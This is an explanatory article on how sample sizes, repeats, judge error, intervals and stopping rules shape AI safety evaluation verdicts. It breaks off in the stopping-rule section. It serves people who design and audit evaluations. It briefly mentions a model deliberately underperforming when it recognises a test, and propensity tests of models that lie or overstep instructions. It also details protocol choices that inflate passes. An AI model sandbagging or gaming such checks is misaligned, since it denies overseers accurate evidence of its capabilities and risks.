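# How Sample Sizes, Repeats and Stopping Rules Change AI Safety Evaluation Results

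## How an evaluation protocol produces a pass or a fail

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or whether it does so when it has the chance. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that respond to a written prompt with text or, if they have the tools, with actions on a computer. Developers, government institutes and private testing firms run these tests before a model is released. The result is usually a number, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused, and the system passes if that number meets a requirement and fails if it doesn't.

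The *harm rate* is the probability that a single run of the test produces the harmful outcome. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that this rate depends on the model, but also on how testers try to draw out the behaviour, what they count as harm, which threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these changes the rate, even when the model stays the same. The full set of such procedures is the *evaluation protocol*, and there is no settled way of writing one. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 announcement of draft guidance.

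### From item to verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with the Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, includes a test of whether the model refuses to help with malicious programming, such as writing malware. The test has 61 malicious prompts, called *items*. Anthropic ran each item 10 times, for a total of 610 scored runs, or *trials*. Runs of an item after the first are *repeats*. Each trial is scored as refused or not, and the scores are combined into an aggregate, which for Mythos 5.1 was a refusal rate of 90.3%. Anthropic then compared this with the 90.7% of an earlier model, Mythos 5, and judged the two comparable. Nearly every evaluation moves in this way from items to trials, scores, an aggregate, a comparison and a verdict, and chance or choice affects each step.

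Those 61 prompts stand in for all the malicious requests people might type, and another 61 would have given a somewhat different score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's statistical guidance from February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on a test's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Uncertainty about the wider universe is larger because it includes the chance involved in which questions the testers picked. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the wider universe.

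Items can also fail to test what they are meant to test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, read ten prompts that an earlier study had treated as requests for political activity forbidden by OpenAI's policy. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that broke no rule. A model that answers those last two prompts looks less safe than it is.

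The same prompt can get a refusal in one trial and compliance in the next, because a language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and draws from them at random. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draw ranges. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that outputs can still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of the way a provider batches requests. Variation between runs can change the safety label. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of one small model matched the majority label from twenty runs 92.5% of the time.

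Suppose a test has I items, each run R times. If B is the variance between items and W is the variance between runs of the same item, the variance of the average score, as an estimate for the wider universe of items, is roughly B/I + W/(I × R). More repeats shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both. The balance between B and W differs from test to test, even when the average scores are similar. NIST compared two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%, and found that one task had steadier answers to the same question but more variation in scores from question to question.

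Scoring adds error of its own. The grader may be a person, a simple rule or, very often, another language model, which the literature calls a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues work out what a judge's mistakes do to an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals that testers playing the attacker are judged to have achieved. If the true rate is a, and the judge recognises a share T of real successes and wrongly counts a share F of failures as successes, then the rate it reports will on average be

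T × a + F × (1 − a).

In one example, two systems have the same true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge's true positive rate (T) is 0.76 and its false positive rate (F) is 0.16, so the expected reported rate is 0.46. On the second, T is 0.90 and F is 0.30, so the expected reported rate is 0.60. The second system looks much worse only because of the grading. This is presumably why *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) ranks statistical tests on raw judge scores as the most dangerous of the common analysis choices it considers. Strict grading can also be deliberate. Anthropic grades harmful-request tests conservatively to catch more kinds of failure, and this grading flagged many answers for containing procedural detail even though they actively discouraged drug use.

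Testers next choose how to combine scores. They can average over all trials, take the majority label for each item, or report the worst case. They can also set an *attempt budget*, the number of tries at one goal that the protocol merges into a single success or failure. A larger budget makes success more likely. Finally, testers set the threshold and the *stopping rule*, which fixes when data collection ends. If they instead end or extend the test based on the results so far (*optional stopping*), that alone can change how often a system passes.

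### What a pass means in different tests

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do, and a low score is a pass. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks relevant to known biological weapons and treated any score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, which counts as failing both, although 0.81 is so close to the threshold that a rerun might have scored below it. A fail need not block a release. These results supported Anthropic's view that the model may be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, so the company kept its safeguards in place.

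An evaluation can also be inconclusive. On a simulated influence campaign, a version of the model without the usual training against harmful requests reached median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 over eight attempts at each of two scenarios. Those scores were in the range associated with Anthropic's higher risk tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model was near the ceiling of what the test could measure and the campaign's targets were simulated users.

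A pass on a dangerous-capability test is weaker evidence than a fail, because a model that completes the task has shown it can, while one that doesn't may just have been prompted badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue on these grounds in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations set a lower bound on capability and never an upper one. They add that a model might underperform on purpose if it recognised the test.

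Refusal tests and red-team tests instead measure whether the model declines harmful requests, with whatever safeguards the protocol switches on. In a red-team test, people or programs try to get round the refusals. A pass means that harmful answers were rare enough, or absent, for the requests and amount of effort tested. A very capable model can pass even if it has the knowledge to do harm.

Propensity tests measure how likely a model is to lie, cheat or overstep its instructions when nobody has asked it to. They rarely have a natural pass mark. For its behavioural audit, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which one model probed the model under study in simulated situations and another scored the behaviour on several dozen dimensions. The absolute scores depend heavily on which situations the testers wrote, so Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. A pass then means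 doing no worse than an earlier model, and the result can depend on which one is chosen. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic also acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of sessions.

### Inflated passes and inflated fails

A protocol choice can make a system look safer than it is (an *inflated pass*) or more dangerous than it is (an *inflated fail*). Both terms apply to reported rates as well as verdicts, and neither implies anything about motive.

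Developers often gain from inflated passes and their critics from inflated fails, but the incentives can also run the other way. A developer can benefit from an alarming capability score, which makes its model look powerful, or from a poor score for last year's model, which makes this year's safeguards look better. An outside tester gets attention for reporting a spectacular failure, but may prefer a comfortable pass if the next contract, or early access to the next model, depends on the developer's goodwill. Kaur is right that evaluation involves a conflict of interest that better methods cannot remove, and recommends independent evaluators for that reason. Independence helps with the developer's incentives but not the evaluator's own, so who ran a test is a poor guide to the direction of its errors.

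Even without incentives, chance produces both errors. Suppose a system meets a requirement only if it causes harm in fewer than one trial in 200, and a protocol checks this by demanding zero failures. A system with a harm rate of 2% does not meet the requirement, but if the trials are independent, it has a 0.98ⁿ chance of passing a protocol with n trials. With the same system, prompts, grader and rule, it passes 67% of the time with 20 trials and 1.8% of the time with 200.

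The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a problem of a stated size. Against a 2% harm rate, the short test has a power of 33% and the long one 98%. Any such test can make two errors. It can miss a real problem, which here produces an inflated pass, or it can raise a false alarm by failing a system that meets the requirement. Under a zero-failure rule, false alarms become more likely as the test gets longer, because even a system with a harm rate of 0.1%, which comfortably meets the requirement, will eventually produce a failure.

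| Trials, with zero failures allowed | Chance of a pass at a 2% harm rate | Chance of a pass at a 0.1% harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 98% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 82% |
| 2,000 | practically 0% | 14% |

If a protocol allows the same number of failures however many trials are run, someone who wants a pass can run 20 trials, and someone who wants a fail can run 2,000. A rule that allows failures in proportion to the number of trials avoids this problem. As the test grows, it becomes less likely to pass a system that fails more often than the acceptable rate or to fail one that fails less often, except when the system's true failure rate is right at the limit.

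How much of each error to tolerate depends on how bad its consequences are. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for studies of whether AI helps people do harm, treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm and recommends at least 95% power with a false-alarm rate of 5%. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) uses 80% power as its threshold for medical trials. Kaur uses the consequences of each error to set how strong the evidence should be. In Kaur's approach, a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and who starts from even odds that the system is safe, should want a clean result to shift those odds by a factor of 100.

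A *confidence interval* is a range that shows how uncertain an estimate is because of chance. The method used to compute it would cover the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. In an example from the medical guide, two trials of a drug both estimate a hazard ratio of 0.82, where anything below 1 favours the drug. With 500 patients, the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.18, which is compatible with both a large benefit and harm. With 4,500 patients, it runs from 0.74 to 0.91. The width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times the sample.

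Intervals are easiest to forget when the result is perfect. On 300 harmful prompts about elections, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly 99.67% of the time, give or take 0.66 points. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer service (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), the figure was 100%, and the card prints no interval. The simplest textbook formula gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures, but this is a defect of the formula, since the true harm rate may still be above zero.

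### Random error and a changed estimand

The 20-versus-200 example involves only random error. The harm rate was 2% in both tests, which differed in how reliably they could detect it. Other protocol choices change the quantity that a score is meant to estimate, which statisticians call the *estimand*. Chouldechova and colleagues give the medical example of comparing one group's survival after two years with another's after three. Adding patients would make each figure more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

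Adding a system prompt can greatly change a model's refusal results. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67% (± 0.73 points) without a system prompt and 99.53% (± 0.08) with the consumer service's prompt. The gap is far larger than either margin of error, and it means the harmful response rate was more than ten times higher without the prompt (5.3%) than with it (0.5%). Both results are valid, but each supports a verdict only about the configuration tested. The lower harmless rate is relevant to a company building its own product on the model without a system prompt, while the higher one describes what consumers encounter, before the further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

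The gap can be even wider in capability tests. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities in the original benchmark and 71% after other researchers gave it better supporting software. Running ten times as many trials with the original set-up would only have narrowed the interval around 5%.

The quantity an evaluation estimates can change just because the testers count something different. Kaur examines an old disclosure for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the testers had sampled five for each prompt, 1,640 in all. For one flagged prompt, only about half of the responses were harmful. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response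 could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.1%, and the published counts are not enough to narrow that range. Testing ten times as many prompts and reporting them in the same way would have narrowed the interval for the rate per prompt but left the rate per response unknown.

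## What a fixed number of trials can establish

In the simplest design, the testers decide in advance what counts as one trial and how many to run, then run exactly that many. If the system never does the harmful thing in those trials, the testers can set an upper limit on the harm rate, but they can't conclude that the rate is zero. The limit depends only on the number of trials and the confidence level.

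### Zero failures

If the trials are independent and each has a harm rate of p, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the harm rate at which this probability is exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. For 20 clean trials, the exact limit is 13.9% and the shortcut gives 15%. For 300, they are 0.99% and 1%.

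Solving for n shows that testers need at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) clean trials to conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below p. They need 59 clean trials to bound the rate below 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials.

Under the consumer system prompt, Mythos 5.1 gave no harmful responses to Anthropic's 300 election prompts, for a reported score of 100%. If those prompts behave like independent trials, this result is just enough to rule out a harmful response rate of 1% with 95% confidence, but it is still compatible with a rate slightly below that.

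These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is the chance that the true rate is above the limit. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for that error. Its upper limit after a clean run is about 3.7/n, so bounding the rate below 1% takes 368 trials. Readers have to guess which kind of limit a report gives unless it is labeled.

Calculating the probability that this system's harm rate is below the limit requires a prior, a distribution of belief about the rate before the test. The 95% was calculated without one, so it is not that probability. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the 95% limit after n clean trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), so 298 trials give the same limit as 299 without a prior. The two interpretations therefore give almost the same result, but only under this prior, which assigns a 50% probability to the system doing harm more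 than half the time. Few people would believe this of a commercial model, and someone with a lower starting estimate would end with a lower limit.

The false alarms that come with a zero-failure rule remain a problem at this length: a system with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing a 299-trial test. Testers can lower that chance by allowing a failure or two and running more trials:

| Failures allowed | Trials to bound the rate below 5% | Trials to bound the rate below 1% | Chance that a system with a 0.1% harm rate passes the 1% test |
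|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 97% |

In all three designs for the 1% requirement, a system with a harm rate of exactly 1% passes at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the testers choose the row before they start. If they plan 299 trials, see a failure and then extend the test to 473, they are using a different rule that is more likely to pass a bad system.

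### Intervals when failures are few

Once failures appear, the testers need an interval, and there are several ways to compute one. The most common uses the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. If p̂ is the observed rate, the normal-approximation interval (also called the Wald interval) is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), where many observed rates are close to zero, rejects this formula, partly because it gives an interval of zero width when a run has no failures. With one failure, the interval usually extends below zero, or above 100% if the rate counts successes. For example, the harmless rate on Anthropic's election prompts without the system prompt is 99.67% plus or minus 0.66 points, so the interval reaches 100.33%.

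The Wilson interval changes one thing. The normal approximation computes the spread from the observed rate, whereas Wilson's method computes it from each candidate rate in turn and keeps the candidates that fit the data. Its limits are the two solutions for p of

(p̂ − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n.

The centre of Wilson's interval lies between p̂ and one half, roughly as if the testers had added two successes and two failures to the data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives an example with a success rate of 88% over 30 texts, where the normal approximation runs from 76.3% to 99.6% and Wilson's interval from 71.9% to 95.5%.

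The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities, and with zero failures it gives the bound derived above. It covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is often wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, updates it with the data and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. With a uniform prior, k failures in n trials give a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and standard software can compute the interval's limits with one line of code.

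Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. Intervals from the normal approximation contained it too rarely at every size, and even at 100 questions the 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to imitate new samples, also did badly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even in the smallest tests, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. On real data from a 20-question test of tool use, some normal intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

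A shortfall of 2.5 points sounds tolerable, but it is an average over success rates from 0 to 1, and safety tests mostly live at one end of that range. Fixing the harm rate at 1% and running 100 trials gives a very different picture:

| Method | Interval for 0 failures in 20 | Interval for 1 failure in 300 | Coverage at a 1% harm rate, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.3% to 1.0% | 63% |
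| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.06% to 1.9% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.01% to 1.8% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 0.08% to 1.8% | 92% |

The normal approximation fails here mainly because 37% of such tests produce no failures, and each of those yields an interval from 0 to 0, which is an inflated pass. A thousand trials at a harm rate of 0.1% do no better, because the approximation's accuracy depends on the expected number of failures, which is one in both cases. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the central limit theorem with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints" in the full title of their paper. This advice is therefore too lenient for rare harms, and they decline to name a size above which the approximation is safe.

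Wilson's interval also has a weakness at very low harm rates. At a harm rate of 0.17% and 100 trials, it covers the true rate only 84% of the time, although *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for as few as three runs and describes its coverage as near-nominal even at extreme success rates. It misses when a single failure puts the whole interval above the true rate, which makes the system look more dangerous than it is. A tester who mainly worries about overstating safety can accept that error. When a verdict has to withstand challenges from both sides, the guaranteed coverage of Clopper–Pearson seems worth the extra width, and Kaur's reporting template asks for it.

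Comparing two models on the same questions requires different methods, and the evidence about which work best has changed since 2025. Bowyer and colleagues recommended a Bayesian method for paired results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* tested it against an older formula by Bonett and Price, which had better worst-case coverage, produced fewer false alarms and ran much faster. The two papers agree about the bootstrap, and in the later paper's simulations no bootstrap variant reached its stated coverage on paired pass-or-fail data, even with 100 items.

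### Items, repeats and clusters

All of these intervals treat every trial as a fresh, independent draw, and ten runs of one prompt are not ten independent draws from the universe of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by imagining that the n items come at random from a much larger, unseen population. With K runs of each item, this gives the variance formula introduced earlier, in which B is the variance between items and W the variance within them:

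(B + W/K)/n.

The standard error is the square root of this. A pass-or-fail test with a harm rate of about 5.3% could have B = 0.02 and W = 0.03. With 100 items and one run per item, the standard error would be √(0.05/100), or 0.022. Ten runs per item would reduce it to √(0.023/100), or 0.015. Infinitely many runs would only reduce it to 0.014, because the 100 items would still be a sample.

An analyst who pools the 1,000 scores and treats them as independent gets a standard error of √(0.05/1,000), or 0.007, which is less than half the correct figure. If the requirement is a harm rate below 7% and the observed rate is 5.3%, the pooled analysis gives an upper limit of 6.7%, which passes, while the correct analysis gives 8.3%, which fails. A standard error of 0.007 would be correct for 1,000 different items run once each, a design that needs the same number of model runs but 900 more prompts.

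How many repeats are worth running depends on the ratio of W to B. Miller recommends adding repeats until W/K is much smaller than B. In an example where item difficulty is uniformly distributed and scores are 0 or 1, two runs per item cut the variance by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half. More runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to remove the noise with fewer trials. In a true-or-false test, for example, the model's chance of answering correctly might vary evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance rounds to 0 or 1. This removes the noise within items but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating questions cannot reduce that variance. In a harm test, the same rounding could hide a prompt that draws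 a harmful answer one time in ten.

#### Fixed questions or questions like them

Whether B belongs in the formula depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full NIST report (AI 800-3) behind the agency's guidance, calls accuracy on the fixed questions benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the wider universe of questions generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy involves no sampling of questions, so B drops out and the variance is W/(nK). In the worked case, the standard error is 0.0055 for accuracy on the 100 prompts themselves and 0.015 for accuracy on prompts like them. The pooled figure of 0.007 is too large for the first claim and too small for the second.

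Evaluators can leave out between-item variance when their claim covers only the items tested, as when a developer has patched 40 known attacks and wants to show that those 40 no longer work. They can also leave it out when checking whether a new version of a model scores differently on the same regression test. They must include it when the claim is about what users or attackers will type, as is nearly every claim that a system is safe to release.

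Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. In its basic form, such a model sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the AI system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve. Fitting it to many systems at once lets results from one system help estimate how hard a question is for another. Across 22 language models and three benchmarks, the estimates were close to simple averages but had narrower intervals. NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, shows that the usual interval around a simple average is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

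The narrower intervals depend on stronger assumptions. A bell curve of difficulties is plausible for science questions, but less obviously right for a refusal test on which a model handles 290 prompts correctly every time and always fails on the same ten. When no system fails on any item, the data contain almost no information about how difficulty varies, so the mixed model adds little to the zero-failure bound.

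#### Related items

Items can also resemble one another. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, translate one question into several languages or attach several questions to one passage. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error. For every pair of items in the same cluster, it multiplies their deviations from the overall average, divides the product by n² and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If a model tends to pass or fail the items in a cluster together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, where each mathematics problem appears in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large.

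The design effect is a rougher version that is useful for planning. With m trials per cluster and a correlation ρ between trials in the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The same formula applies to repeats. In the worked case ρ is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so ten repeats give a factor of 4.6, and the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 217 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much more a score varies when school mathematics problems share templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation between draws was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Intervals that assumed the problems were independent were equally wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

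Clustered methods only partly correct this problem when there are few clusters, because a handful of templates gives a poor estimate of how much templates differ. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85% in Qiu's ten-template case. On coding tasks from two software repositories, intervals from the same method contained the true score 53% of the time. Qiu restored coverage to between 93% and 98% by estimating ρ beforehand from other data and widening the interval accordingly. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors gave too little coverage in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model with a term for clusters achieved the right coverage. They had generated the artificial data from that same model, which gave it an advantage, although it still performed well when they changed the distribution of true success rates. Anglin found in simulations that analysts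 need to correct both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom (a measure of how much information the variance estimate is based on).

### What a clean red-team result proves

An upper limit describes the rates that the data leave open. Kaur's paper addresses a different matter, namely how far a clean result should move someone's opinion. It compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate that is some fraction r of it, usually half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the clean result under the first divided by its probability under the second:

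Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

The prior odds that the system is in the elevated state, multiplied by Λ, give the odds after the test. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean run gives Λ = 0.073, which cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the odds fall by only about 23%. A clean run is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even a system with the elevated rate would probably produce one.

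The *boundary rate* is the harm rate below which no feasible test can shift the odds by the required factor. If the largest feasible test has N trials and Λ must fall to τ, the boundary rate is roughly −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, meaning the test only has to halve the odds, it is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic misuse is rarer than that, since nobody has measured the base rates. For any category that is rarer, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

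The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and model runs keep getting cheaper. I don't think cheaper runs solve the benchmark's problem, because independent prompts are scarce. A developer can easily buy a million runs, but it is much harder to get a million prompts that aren't derived from a few hundred templates.

The *crossing rate* is the harm rate at which a clean run and a run with exactly one failure carry equal weight. It is approximately ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), or 0.13% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean run below this rate, but Kaur finds the clean run stronger above it, by a factor of 1.4 at a harm rate of 1%. At 1%, the elevated hypothesis predicts about five failures in 520 prompts and the acceptable one predicts between two and three, so a single failure also favours the acceptable hypothesis, though a little less strongly than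 a clean run does.

The choice of acceptable rate matters as much as the number of prompts. Cutting the odds of a 1% elevated rate tenfold takes 458 clean prompts if the acceptable rate is 0.5%, but 255 if it is 0.1%. A report that quotes a likelihood ratio therefore has to state both rates.

Detecting a difference between two models' harm rates takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one. For each of eight evaluation suites, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons between a model with a harm rate of 1% and one with a rate of 0.5%. Power, the chance of detecting the difference, ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. It was 22.6% for AdvBench. Power of 80% takes about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test and 4,670 in a two-sided test, whereas 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to bound a single model's harm rate below 1%.

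These percentages describe sample sizes more than the suites themselves. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the suites at the two ends of the range don't measure harmful compliance. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that a model should answer, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The calculation also treats the two models' results as independent. If both models answer the same prompts, Miller's paired analysis subtracts the variation they share. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the number of prompts needed would fall from 3,679 to about 1,940, which is still more than most of these suites contain.

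### When the assumptions fail

Kaur's theorems require approximately independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. The first requirement is easy to test with numbers. Suppose 300 prompts come from 30 templates, ten from each, and the system's overall harm rate is 1%. A beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for such data, lets the harm rate vary between templates:

| Correlation within a template | Chance of zero failures in 300 prompts |
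|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.74 | 57% |
| 1 (all ten succeed or fail together) | 74% |

Qiu found a correlation of 0.74 for mathematics templates but only 0.037 for software repositories in the same study, so there is no safe default. Neither figure comes from a refusal test. Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the chance of an inflated pass, and bringing that chance back below 5% would take 43 templates and 430 prompts.

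Trials are even less independent when a person or program adapts each attempt to the last. Kaur counts an entire campaign of such attempts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, and considers counting the prompts separately the most likely way to misuse the method in the evaluator's favour. A campaign can still provide far more evidence than a passive prompt. In an invented example, a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 passive prompts that produce no harmful response, at a harm rate of 0.1%. If it would break 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence of safety. Estimating these two rates requires testing the campaign on reference models known to be unsafe and acceptable, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report the results of such checks.

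The calculation also requires a scoring rule that is fixed before anyone sees the results. The theorems hold for any such rule. A stricter rule counts more answers as harmful, which raises p and can lift a category above the boundary, but the claim is then about a broader class of answers. Changing the rule after seeing the results invalidates the calculation, because someone can then turn a failure into a clean run by redefining harm.

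Even a fixed judge makes mistakes. If it catches only 76% of harmful answers and never raises a false alarm, a system with a true harm rate of 1% has an apparent rate of 0.76%. Bounding the true rate below 1% then takes 393 trials with no flagged answers, instead of 299. Better detection can partly substitute for more trials, and may well be cheaper when harms are rare.

Even when both conditions are met, the bound depends on the choice of prompts. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A bound from benchmark prompts therefore can't be assumed to hold for everyday use. The finding doesn't show that the benchmarks misrepresent attackers, because ordinary queries are not attacks.

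### Deriving the minimum sample size

General-purpose minimum sample sizes serve different purposes. The software that accompanies *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports no statistics below 15 items, because its methods become unreliable there. Meeting that minimum does not show that a system is safe, since 15 clean trials still leave an upper limit of 18% on the harm rate. Miller suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions, based on detecting a three-point difference between two models with 80% power. A thousand clean trials bound the harm rate below 0.3%, which is low enough for rude answers but far too high for help with a biological weapon.

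The minimum has to come from the claim, because the same clean run can be ample for one statement and useless for another. Most of the following figures are Kaur's, with an acceptable rate of half the stated one, and the last row extends the same power calculation to rarer harms:

| Claim | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean run halves the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
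| A system at this rate has under a 5% chance of a clean run | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| A clean run cuts the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 80% power to detect a halving of the rate, per model | 3,679 | about 37,000 | about 371,000 |

The choice of column depends on how much harm is acceptable, which statistics cannot determine. If a developer expects 10,000 requests of some kind and could accept at most ten harmful answers, the relevant rate is 0.1%. The choice of row depends on the claim the developer wants to make. Claiming that a model is safer than the last one requires the bottom row. A developer who has planned only enough trials for the second row will probably find no significant difference, which is easily mistaken for evidence that the two models are equally safe.

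The planner then adjusts the number of trials for how the test will run. For a 1% limit, the starting number is 299. If the judge catches 76% of harmful answers, this rises to 393. If the prompts also come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between detected failures in the same family, the test needs 57 families, or 570 prompts. It would need more still if the planner allowed for a failure or two so that a good system is likely to pass.

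For a comparison between models, Miller gives the number of items as

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (V + W₁/K₁ + W₂/K₂)/δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, V is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' long-run scores, W₁ and W₂ are the models' within-item variances, and K₁ and K₂ are their numbers of repeats. The constants z₁ and z₂ set the false-alarm rate and the power, and are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual 5% and 80%. When the number of items is fixed, the formula can be solved for δ to find the smallest detectable difference. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers this difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

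The planner has to estimate every input except δ and the error rates from earlier data or a pilot, and high estimates are safer than low ones. The planner also has to fix the number of trials before the main test begins, unless the protocol uses a sequential method designed for early stopping. If the developer cannot run that many trials, it can make a weaker claim that needs fewer, such as a limit of 1% instead of 0.01%. For harms below the boundary rate, Kaur wants the developer to state that clean results cannot certify the category at any feasible scale, and to name the other evidence behind the decision.

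## How stopping and retrying rules distort results

The limits and sample sizes for a fixed design hold only if the testers choose the number of trials before they see any results. But Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that AI audits often use only 10 to 50 cases, and that auditors decide partway through which cases to add and when to stop. Making these choices during testing can change both how often a system passes and what harm rate the testers report, even if every trial is run honestly and graded correctly.

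### Checking until the system passes

Suppose a system has a harm rate of 2%, its trials are independent, and the protocol passes it once the observed rate is below 1%. If the testers check only once, after 101 trials, the system passes with no failures or one, because 1/101 is just under 1%. The probability of this is

0.98¹⁰¹ + 101 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.398.

Now suppose the testers check after every trial from the 20th to the 101st and stop at the first pass. A single failure keeps the observed rate at 1% or higher until trial 101, so an early pass requires a clean record. If the first 20 trials are clean, the system passes immediately. If they contain exactly one failure, it can still pass at trial 101, provided the next 81 trials are clean. The chance of a pass is

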